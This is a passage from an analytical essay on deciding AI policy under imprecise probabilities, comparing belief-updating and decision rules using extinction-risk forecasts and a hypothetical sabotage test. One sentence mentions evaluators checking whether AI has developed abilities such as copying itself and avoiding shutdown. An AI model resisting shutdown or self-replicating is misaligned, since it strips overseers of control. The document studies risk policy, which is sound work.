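There is still a reasonable case for using the AI questions. AI can't cause extinction by 2100 unless it becomes powerful by then, so someone who keeps underestimating its progress may also be underestimating the danger. Forecasters have made the same error outside that tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH and other benchmarks.

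But disagreement about capabilities explains little of the disagreement about danger. In the tournament's follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics' median was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. The groups disagreed more about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

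The superforecasters' own answers indicate how much a correction might change their estimate. When the tournament asked them to assume human-level AI by 2070, their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Suppose the benchmarks convince a superforecaster that AI will certainly arrive that early, and they adopt 1% as their prior for the danger hypothesis. An alarm then raises it to 3.9%, still below the 5% threshold, so they would proceed. Dropping the superforecasters from the set has a much larger effect than correcting their mistake, because it also discards their view of what powerful AI would do.

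An alpha-cut removes whole priors, and each prior covers many questions. Someone could consistently combine the experts' benchmark forecasts with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. If the credal set includes that combination, the cut keeps it, and the lower bound on extinction risk stays at 0.38% whatever α is. An analyst who wants the benchmark results to count against low extinction estimates has to argue that no reasonable person would hold both views.

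Forecasts of dangerous capabilities are more relevant, and a few have resolved. Epoch AI's respondents estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. If the questions are independent, these forecasts imply an 11.7% chance of all three rising, slightly less than the 12.5% implied by answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge any forecaster by, but even a group this worried about AI underestimated how much it would help people make weapons.

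### Belief inertia and the price in coherence

The philosopher Seamus Bradley presents the alpha-cut in *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong* as a small change to the usual update rule that lets very wide credal sets learn. It was not designed for ranking experts. The cut drops priors that gave the evidence a probability of 0, and also those that gave it a low probability compared with the other priors. For the earlier coin example, Bradley finds in *Coherence, Learning and Invariance* that if a set starts at 0 to 1, its width after n flips appears to be roughly proportional to 1/√n.

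The cut can also end belief inertia for the danger hypothesis. If the priors range from 0 to 1, a member with prior p gives the sabotage test a probability of 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) of raising an alarm, which is at most 80%. With α at 0.5, the rule keeps only members that gave the alarm at least half that maximum, or 40%, so an alarm removes every prior below 1/3. The remaining members update to between 67% and 100%, and the committee restricts. If the test raises no alarm, the same rule removes every prior above 2/3, and the remaining members update to between 0 and 33%.

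A single mediocre test has moved a committee from no opinion to a strong one. The alarm counts twice, once when Bayes' rule multiplies every member's odds by four and again when the cut removes the members who thought danger unlikely. An α of 0.25 or less prevents the jump after one alarm, because even a member certain of safety gave the alarm a quarter of the highest probability any member gave it. But with an α of 0.1, two independent alarms still produce an interval from 40% to 100%.

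*Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar difficulty, which it calls the unit sample problem. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads once, an α above about 0.5 drops the view that the coin is fair, although a fair coin lands heads half the time. With a die or a lottery, a much lower α is enough to drop the view that it is fair. The paper proposes that evidence should count against a prior only if the prior gave it a probability below 50%. Under this rule, the superforecasters' failures would still count against them, but the four outcomes would also count against the experts, who gave each one less than 50%.

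The results also depend on whether the analyst cuts once, on all the evidence, or after each new piece. With an α of 0.1, the superforecasters pass on each of the four AI questions separately, since their lowest ratio is 0.27. They fail if the analyst treats the questions as independent and multiplies the four ratios. Peden and colleagues describe an agent who sees 200 heads in a row, moves to an interval from 75% to 100% after the first one and then stops learning. A prior fixed at 75% passes every single-flip test at an α of 0.75, although it gave the whole sequence a probability of about 1 in 10²⁵. Cutting on the total evidence would remove that prior. With repeated cutting, members that fail early also can't return if later evidence favours them, which Kovach calls a primacy effect.

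Even a single cut can lead a person into bets that lose money whatever happens. Bradley illustrates this with an example he credits to the statistician Marco Cattaneo. A fair coin decides which of two lotteries will be drawn. Lottery A is fair, and nobody knows anything about the odds in lottery B. Suppose each has 100 tickets and α is 0.1.

1. Before the flip, the person pays $0.49 for a bet that returns $1 if the coin lands heads, which selects lottery A.
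2. They learn the number of the winning ticket. Lottery A gave that ticket a probability of 1%, but some members of the set thought lottery B almost certain to produce it.
3. The cut removes the members who gave the ticket a low probability. Among those left, the highest probability of heads is 1/(0.1 × 101), or about 10%.
4. The person now pays $0.90 for a bet that returns $1 if the coin landed tails.

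They have paid $1.39 for a certain return of $1. This happens whichever ticket wins, so they could have predicted the change of mind before the draw. With 100 tickets, an α below about 0.02 prevents the loss. Bradley leaves open whether a small enough α always prevents it, but guesses that it does when the number of possible results is finite.

He also considers rejecting the principle that someone who accepts each bet in a sequence must accept the whole sequence. Peden and colleagues answer that the person then has to remember their past decisions, which seems easy enough for a regulator that keeps records. They also give an example in which an agent buys bets on heads and on tails at the same time for a total of $1.20 but can win only $1. Bradley's formula rules out that particular loss because it makes one cut for both bets, whereas the agent in the example makes a separate cut for each.

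### Relative maximum likelihood

Cheng (2021), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, proposes moving the whole set towards its best predictors instead of cutting off the worst. If C is the set and C* contains the members that gave the evidence the highest probability, the new set consists of all mixtures

λ × (a member of C*) + (1 − λ) × (a member of C)

and Bayes' rule then updates each one. (Cheng writes α for the mixing weight; λ avoids confusion with the cut.) The table applies both rules to the set from 0.38% to 3%. It assumes that neither group treats the benchmark results as evidence about extinction.

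| Rule | Four independent questions | One event, ratio 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule alone | 0.38% to 3% | 0.38% to 3% |
| Alpha-cut, α = 0.1 | 2.6% to 3% | 0.38% to 3% |
| Relative maximum likelihood, λ = 0.1 | 2.7% to 3% | 1.1% to 3% |
| Best predictor only | 3% | 3% |

The two rules nearly agree when the forecasting record strongly favours one group. When the record is weak, the alpha-cut leaves the set unchanged, while Cheng's rule, relative maximum likelihood, still pulls the superforecasters' estimates towards the experts'. An analyst who doubts that accuracy on benchmark forecasts is good evidence of accuracy about danger should therefore prefer the alpha-cut. Another objection to Cheng's rule, from Kovach, is that it can drop a good predictor and keep a worse one. In his example, it discards a prior that gave the observed event 80% and keeps a mixture that gave it 65%. However,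 Cheng's rule avoids the alpha-cut's abrupt change when a likelihood ratio crosses the threshold, which matters here because the ratio is so uncertain.

### What 2030 can settle

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030 and cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, labour force participation in rich countries, software's share of the American economy, and nuclear weapon use that causes significant casualties. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The superforecasters' likelihood falls to a ninth of the experts' if he does, but if he doesn't, the experts' likelihood is still 92% of the superforecasters', so no moderate α would drop either group.

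The follow-up's participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds about the danger. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Forecasts like these can be scored, but the institute leaves open how much accuracy about 2030 should affect trust in estimates for 2100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise describes extending track-record methods to distant questions as an open problem.

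Extinction forecasts can't be scored in the ordinary way. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts, and survival barely distinguishes between them. A 20% forecast of extinction by 2100, with the risk spread evenly over the years from now, implies a 98.8% chance that humanity reaches the end of 2030. Even survival to the end of the century would be almost as likely under the experts' 3% as under the superforecasters' 0.38%. With an α of 0.1, survival to 2100 would drop only estimates above about 90%.

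## How the width of the set determines indecision

Expert weights and forecasting records leave much of the disagreement about AI danger unresolved, so a committee may still have a wide credal set when new evidence arrives. How often the committee then reaches a verdict depends on the width of the set, the decision threshold and the strength of the evidence.

### The indecision window

Let a and b be the log-odds of the lowest and highest priors, t the log-odds of the threshold, and ℓ the natural logarithm of the evidence's likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule adds ℓ to both ends of the set. The committee is undecided when the threshold lies between the updated ends:

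a + ℓ < t < b + ℓ

Rearranging the two inequalities gives

t − b < ℓ < t − a

Every member of the set supports proceeding below this window and restricting above it. The window's width is (t − a) − (t − b) = b − a, the same as the credal set's. The threshold and the two end priors determine the window's position.

For a set from 1% to 10% and a threshold of 5%, the log-odds are −4.595 and −2.197 for the priors and −2.944 for the threshold, so the window runs from −0.747 to 1.651. In the sabotage test from the earlier examples, an alarm has an ℓ of 1.39, which is inside the window, and silence has an ℓ of −1.39, which is below it. Silence would therefore let the committee proceed, but an alarm would not be enough for it to restrict.

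### How often the evidence falls inside it

To find how often a committee is undecided, suppose a test gives graded results rather than just an alarm or silence. Its log-likelihood ratio follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, centred on −2 if the danger hypothesis is false and on +2 if it is true. A result of ℓ must be e^ℓ times as probable under danger as under safety, and these numbers meet this requirement because the ratio of the two curves at ℓ is exp[((ℓ + 2)² − (ℓ − 2)²)/8] = e^ℓ. Someone who counted every positive result as an alarm would be right 84% of the time. Because the test is hypothetical, the percentages that follow are calculated rather than measured.

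For the set from 1% to 10%, write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the danger hypothesis is false, the calculation is

lower edge: (−0.747 + 2)/2 = 0.626, and Φ(0.626) = 0.734

upper edge: (1.651 + 2)/2 = 1.825, and Φ(1.825) = 0.966

probability of indecision: 0.966 − 0.734 = 0.232, or 23%

If the hypothesis is true, the curve is centred on +2:

lower edge: (−0.747 − 2)/2 = −1.374, and Φ(−1.374) = 0.085

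upper edge: (1.651 − 2)/2 = −0.175, and Φ(−0.175) = 0.431

probability of indecision: 0.431 − 0.085 = 0.346, or 35%

The table repeats the calculation for a single prior and two wider sets. One set runs from the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI safety leaders' 25%. The other runs from one in a million, about the 5th percentile of the tournament's non-zero forecasts, to 95%, the highest answer in the safety leaders' survey.

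| Priors | Width | Undecided if danger is false | Undecided if danger is true | Restricts although danger is false | Proceeds although danger is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% only | 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 23% |
| 1% to 10% | 2.40 | 23% | 35% | 3.4% | 8.5% |
| 0.38% to 25% | 4.47 | 46% | 60% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| One in a million to 95% | 16.76 | 97% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The last two columns show what a committee gains from a wider set. Someone with a single prior of 3% always reaches a verdict but lets a real danger through 23% of the time. The committee with the set from 0.38% to 25% lets a real danger through 2.7% of the time, because it needs stronger evidence to reach a verdict. It also reaches fewer correct verdicts. When the danger is real, it restricts 38% of the time, compared with 77% for the single prior. Whether the wider set is worthwhile depends on what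 happens in the undecided cases.

### Moving the threshold

A different threshold moves the window without changing its width. Each cell below gives two probabilities of indecision, the first if the danger hypothesis is false and the second if it is true.

| Threshold | 1% to 10% | 0.38% to 25% | One in a million to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42%, 14% | 70%, 30% | 99.7%, over 99.9% |
| 5% | 23%, 35% | 46%, 60% | 97%, over 99.9% |
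| 20% | 8%, 45% | 19%, 74% | 88%, over 99.9% |
| 50% | 2%, 36% | 6%, 64% | 68%, 99% |

A higher threshold moves the window up, away from the results that are likely if there is no danger. With the narrowest set and a threshold of 50%, the committee almost always agrees to proceed when there is no danger, but it is still undecided more than a third of the time when there is.

The width sets a ceiling on indecision. The worst case is a window centred on the average result, which gives a probability of

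2Φ(width / (2 × standard deviation)) − 1

Whatever the threshold, the narrowest set, with a width of 2.40, is undecided at most 45% of the time, and the set with a width of 4.47 at most 74%. Both come close to these ceilings at a threshold of 20% if the danger is real. The widest set's ceiling is above 99.99%, and no threshold in the table makes it decisive both when the danger is real and when it isn't.

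People also disagree about the threshold. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 American national security practitioners, surveyed between April and July 2026, how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. About 35% put the limit below 1%, 26% put it at 5% or higher (including 12% at 20% or higher), and 24% were too uncertain to name one. The respondents came through professional networks, so they don't represent the whole profession, and the survey's catastrophe, the death of more than 10 million people, is milder than the outcome in the danger hypothesis. Still, the answers suggest that a 5% threshold would be contentious even among people who agreed on the probability.

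If a verdict has to hold for every threshold in some range as well as for every prior, the window runs from the lowest threshold minus b to the highest threshold minus a. Its width is then

(b − a) + (highest threshold − lowest threshold), all in log-odds

Allowing thresholds from 1% to 20% adds 3.21 to the window, more than the width of the set from 1% to 10%. For that set, the probability of indecision rises from 23% to 57% if the danger hypothesis is false and from 35% to 71% if it is true. A committee can therefore work hard to narrow its priors and still be undecided because its members value the outcomes differently.

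### Width measured in tests

Each test of the stipulated kind moves the log-odds an average of 2 units toward the truth. The widest set spans 16.8 units, or about eight average tests, between evidence that barely persuades everyone to proceed and evidence that barely persuades everyone to restrict. A committee that starts without evidence must move up 10.9 units before it can restrict, which takes between five and six average tests, or down 5.9 units before it can proceed, which takes about three.

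Test results vary, so a committee can't count on getting the average shift. With n independent tests, the combined log-likelihood ratio has a mean of 2n toward the true hypothesis and a standard deviation of 2√n. The table again gives the probability of indecision, first if the danger hypothesis is false and then if it is true. The first row is for a weaker test, whose average shift is a quarter as large.

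| Evidence | 1% to 10% | 0.38% to 25% | One in a million to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a test | 58%, 77% | 91%, 97% | Over 99.9% in both cases |
| 1 test | 23%, 35% | 46%, 60% | 97%, over 99.9% |
| 2 tests | 10%, 16% | 21%, 29% | 75%, 99% |
| 4 tests | 3%, 4% | 6%, 8% | 30%, 76% |
| 8 tests | 0.3%, 0.4% | 0.6%, 0.8% | 4%, 18% |

With four good tests, the difference between the two narrower sets hardly matters. An analyst who expects that much evidence can include both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the safety leaders' 25%, and has little reason to argue about either.

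Eight independent tests are much harder to obtain than eight runs of one test. As before, a 1% chance of a fault that always raises an alarm limits the evidence from repeated alarms to a likelihood ratio of 100, or 4.6 in log-odds. An equal chance of a fault that prevents alarms limits the evidence for safety to −4.6. The committee with the widest set needs 10.9 for a verdict of danger or −5.9 for a verdict of safety, so it could never reach either by repeating such a test. The committee with the set from 0.38% to 25% needs only 2.6 or −1.8, so repetition could be enough.

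### Rules that exclude options

The calculations so far use Walley's maximality rule, which excludes an action if another has a lower expected cost for every member of the set. Levi's E-admissibility rule keeps an action only if it is best for at least one member. With two actions and no exact ties, the rules give the same result, because restricting is best for some member unless proceeding is better for all of them.

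Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares these rules with interval dominance, which excludes an action only if its best expected result is worse than another action's worst. Let p₁ and p₂ now be the lowest and highest probabilities of danger after the evidence. In units of the cost of a needless restriction, proceeding costs between 19p₁ and 19p₂, and restricting costs between 1 − p₂ and 1 − p₁. Interval dominance therefore excludes

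proceeding, if 1 − p₁ < 19p₁, which means p₁ > 5%

restricting, if 19p₂ < 1 − p₂, which means p₂ < 5%

The conditions are the same as before, so all three rules agree. The expected loss from proceeding rises with the probability of danger, p, while the expected loss from restricting falls, so each comparison depends on only one end of the set. If restricting removed only half of a harm of 38, the threshold would still be 5%, but both expected losses would rise with p. For a set from 10% to 30%, restricting would then have the lower expected loss at every probability, at 1 + 18p against 38p. Interval dominance would still keep both actions, because the expected loss from restricting at 30% is 6.4, which is more than the 3.8 from proceeding at 10%.

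With more actions, the rules can differ even without that complication. Suppose the government can also license AI developers, under either a strong licence or a weak one that is slightly cheaper but much less effective. The costs are invented for the example, and the set runs from 1% to 10%.

| Action | Cost if no danger | Cost if danger | Expected cost at 1% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
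| Proceed | 0 | 19 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| Restrict | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Strong licence | 0.60 | 9 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 1.44 |
| Weak licence | 0.58 | 15 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 2.02 |

E-admissibility excludes both licences, because neither has the lowest expected cost under any member of the set. Maximality keeps the strong licence, which has a lower expected cost than restricting at 1% and than proceeding at 10%, so no single alternative is better across the whole set. It excludes the weak licence, which has a higher expected cost than the strong one under every member. Interval dominance keeps even the weak licence, because its lowest expected cost is 0.72 and every other action's highest expected cost is at least 0.99, the figure for restricting.

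A common argument for E-admissibility is that a lottery between other actions can beat the actions this rule excludes. If the government proceeded with probability 45% and restricted otherwise, its expected cost would be 0.55 without danger and 8.55 with it, lower than the strong licence's cost in both cases. Bradley answers that if the lottery is a real option, it belongs on the list, and maximality will then exclude the licence too. If it isn't, he argues, it doesn't matter that it would beat the licence. The reply has some force here, because few governments would decide the future of AI by lottery.

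Bradley also objects that E-admissibility can exclude a sensible hedge. In his example, a coin of unknown bias will land twice, and a bet that both tosses match is always close to the best bet available but never the best. The strong licence is a similar hedge. For any member, its loss is at most 0.54 above that of the member's best action, compared with up to 1.00 for proceeding and 0.80 for restricting. Maximality seems the better rule for a committee that can't agree on the danger, because it keeps such compromises available.

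### Rules that always choose

Under all three of these rules, a narrower set leaves the same options or fewer. Other rules usually pick a single action however wide the set is. The best known is Γ-maximin, named after the letter that statisticians use for a set of priors. It picks the action with the best worst-case expected result. With two actions, it restricts when

19p₂ > 1 − p₁

In a wide set, p₁ is close to 0, so the rule restricts whenever p₂ is above about 1/19, or 5.3%. Raising p₁ from one in a million to almost 5% lowers that cut-off only to about 5%, so whether the rule restricts depends mostly on the highest estimate.

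Minimax regret compares each action with the best one for each member. If a member's probability of danger is p, proceeding costs 20p − 1 more than restricting. The largest regret from proceeding is therefore 20p₂ − 1, at the upper end, and the largest regret from restricting is 1 − 20p₁, at the lower end. The rule restricts when

20p₂ − 1 > 1 − 20p₁, which means (p₁ + p₂)/2 > 5%

The midpoint rule compares the midpoint of the updated interval with the threshold. The Hurwicz rule, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases, gives the same answer here if the weights are equal. The upper estimate has more influence than the lower one because the midpoint is calculated in probability rather than log-odds. Once the upper end, p₂, exceeds 10%, no lower estimate, however small, can bring the midpoint below 5%.

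The table gives the probability of restricting after one stipulated test, if the danger hypothesis is false and then if it is true.

| Rule | 1% to 10% | 0.38% to 25% | One in a million to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality (all members agree) | 3%, 57% | 1%, 38% | Almost never |
| Minimax regret | 17%, 85% | 33%, 94% | 94%, over 99.9% |
| Γ-maximin | 26%, 91% | 46%, 97% | 97%, over 99.9% |

With the widest set, both rules that always choose would restrict at least 94% of the time even if AI were harmless. They avoid indecision, but the evidence barely affects their choices. They are biased toward restriction because the threshold is low. With a threshold of 95%, the lowest estimate would dominate instead, and both rules would nearly always proceed.

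Each rule also has faults that don't depend on the width. Γ-maximin can fail to reflect a comparison on which every member of the set agrees. Bradley compares a bet that pays £1 if a coin of unknown bias lands heads with one that pays £1 only if it lands heads ten times in a row. The first is at least as good under every member, but both have a worst expected value of zero, so the rule ranks them equally. Γ-maximin can also select an action that isn't best under any member. In Troffaes's example of six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%, it selects a guaranteed payment of 2.35, although at each probability in that range some other bet has a higher expected value.

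Adding an option that nobody chooses can change which action minimax regret recommends. With the set from 1% to 10% and only two actions, the largest regrets are 1.00 for proceeding and 0.80 for restricting, so the rule recommends restricting. Suppose the government could also subsidise faster AI development, which gains 1 if there is no danger and loses 80 if there is. Subsidising has the highest expected value at 1%, which raises the largest regret from restricting to 1.18. The rule now recommends proceeding, whose largest regret is still 1.00, compared with 6.20 for subsidising. A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing an extreme option.

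### Set size in machine learning

Credal machine learning systems predict a set of probability distributions instead of one. Researchers can compare those sets with known answers, which nobody can do for the danger hypothesis. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, applied the alpha-cut to neural networks. They stopped training each network in a group at a different point, so that the networks ranged from the best fit to the data down to a fit α times as good. The credal set for a new case contains every distribution within the range of the networks' predictions.

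The paper tested the method on sentence pairs, photographs and medical scans that several people had labelled, and treated the spread of their answers as the true distribution. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true distribution, and efficiency is one minus the average length of the set's intervals. As α fell, coverage tended to rise and efficiency to fall. The paper uses a coin example to show why a high α can exclude the truth. If a fair coin lands heads six times in ten, the best-fitting probability of heads is 60%, and the true value of 50% fits about 0.82 times as well, so any α above 0.82 excludes it.

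Wider sets also made unfamiliar cases harder to recognise. The researchers trained networks on ordinary photographs, showed them pictures of house numbers, and used the spread of each credal set to tell the two apart. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| α | Score on house numbers |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.948 |
| 0.9 | 0.918 |
| 0.6 | 0.862 |
| 0.4 | 0.739 |
| 0.2 | 0.582 |

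At an α of 0.2, the sets were wide even for familiar pictures, so a wide set gave little warning that a picture was unfamiliar. The experiment didn't count undecided cases, but at this setting a system that withheld judgment whenever its set was wide would do so almost as often on familiar pictures as on unfamiliar ones.

In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026) made the width of the set depend on how much similar training data the system had seen. This method scored 0.980 on the house numbers, against 0.969 for their earlier one. They then made decisions from the sets using a version of Γ-maximin that concentrates on the largest losses and always picks an action.

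In one simulated driving experiment, a short route through three hazardous squares had a better average reward than a long detour but ended in a crash about 27% of the time. The agents planned from records with only a few observations of each hazardous square. A cautious agent that used single best estimates took the short route as long as the records contained no crash, because it estimated the danger at zero. The agent with credal sets never crashed, whatever the number of observations. To illustrate why, five safe crossings and an α of 0.1 leave every crash probability up to 37% in the set, since 0.63⁵ is about 0.1.

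The agent's caution helped because the squares were dangerous. If they had been harmless, it would have taken an unnecessary detour while it had few records. In a separate test on degraded medical images, the method reduced the worst losses while lowering average performance only slightly. These results support using wide sets where data are scarce and narrow ones where data are plentiful. A committee on AI danger can't easily copy that approach, because it has no stock of similar cases and the width of its set comes mostly from differences of opinion.

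### Narrowing the set to get a verdict

Whether a prior of 0.38% is reasonable doesn't depend on whether it blocks a decision. An undecided committee may still be tempted to drop such estimates so that it can reach one. One of Berger's criteria for a good class of priors, as listed by Pericchi, is that it should be "big enough to reflect prior uncertainty". A set that an analyst has trimmed until it produces a verdict is unlikely to meet that standard.

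Robust Bayesians return to the set after seeing the results. They start with a broad class of priors, check whether the conclusion varies across it, and ask for more information only if it does. Berger includes this interactive elicitation among the main topics of his overview. This method saves effort because people find it hard to give precise probabilities, and many details of a prior don't affect the answer.

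Suppose the set runs from 0.38% to 25% and the evidence has a log-likelihood ratio of 2. The updated interval is 2.7% to 71%. The committee is undecided because only priors above 0.71% now favour restricting. The analyst can therefore ignore the upper end and ask whether anyone has good grounds for a prior between 0.38% and 0.71%. For example, if the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% covers only extinction, adding permanent disempowerment might raise it above 0.71%. That correction would be legitimate because the omission was already an error before the evidence arrived.

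The risk is that the analyst examines only the estimates that block the nearest verdict. Every set contains estimates with weaknesses, so someone who looks hard enough at one end will usually find a reason to move it. Suppose an analyst is always willing to move whichever end blocks a verdict by up to a factor of two in the odds. Whatever set they report, they are effectively using one from 0.76% to 14.3%. Indecision falls from 46% to 31% if the danger hypothesis is false and from 60% to 43% if it is true. But needless restrictions rise from 1.0% to 2.5% of cases, and failures to stop a real danger rise from 2.7% to 5.7%.

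Those error rates might be acceptable, but then the analyst should report the narrower set from the start. Berger's practice is defensible if the decision determines only which estimates to examine, not the result of the examination. An analyst can make that more likely by stating the grounds for exclusion before the evidence arrives and applying them to both ends of the set. If the analyst finds no independent grounds for exclusion, the committee remains undecided.

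### The default during indecision

A committee's indecision still has consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't count indecision as a defect, because one reason to use sets of priors is that they can represent options as incomparable. Bradley expects rationality only to rule options out, and considers a choice among the rest "arational" rather than irrational because it needs a basis other than the committee's probabilities.

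For a government, that basis is often the default, which is what happens unless someone decides otherwise. For each of two defaults, the table gives the probability that restrictions are in force after one test, first if the danger hypothesis is false and then if it is true.

| Default during indecision | 1% to 10% | 0.38% to 25% | One in a million to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 3%, 57% | 1%, 38% | Almost never |
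| Restrict | 27%, 92% | 47%, 97% | 97%, over 99.9% |

With the widest set, the default settles nearly every case. The second row also almost matches the results for Γ-maximin, since that rule restricts whenever the highest estimate is slightly above the threshold. Adopting Γ-maximin for this decision is therefore nearly the same as making restriction the default.

The committee's members won't agree on the default either. For the set from 0.38% to 25%, changing the default from proceeding to restricting matters only in the undecided cases. It costs 0.46 × 1 = 0.46 on average if there is no danger and saves 0.595 × 19 = 11.3 if there is. A member with prior p gains from the change when

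11.3p > 0.46(1 − p), which means p is above about 3.9%

The superforecasters would vote for proceeding as the default and the safety leaders for restriction, so a vote on the default would only repeat their original disagreement.

Other arguments for a default don't depend on a prior. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, which makes proceeding the default. An argument from reversibility favours a temporary restriction, because a government can lift a restriction but can't undo an extinction. This argument is strongest when better evidence is coming. With this set, a second independent test would reduce indecision from 46% to 21% if there is no danger and from 60% to 29% if there is. The reversibility argument is weaker if restrictions tend to become permanent, or if developers elsewhere continue, so the danger remains.

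A government also needs to apply its default consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each bet on its own is incomparable with refusing it, so a person may refuse both, even though accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. An undecided government could make a similar mistake by restricting AI for several years and then allowing the same development without new evidence. It would forgo some of AI's benefits during the restriction and still face the danger. Some philosophers accept a rule that merely permits such a sequence, but a fixed default with a review date would avoid it.

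At present the default is mostly to proceed, because developers can continue unless someone stops them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that their respondents saw no framework, threshold or process for turning a warning sign into a decision. Respondents were also evenly split on whether reliable warnings would precede AI with human-level abilities in all domains, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. If no warning comes, an undecided committee will remain so, and development will continue without the committee's agreement.
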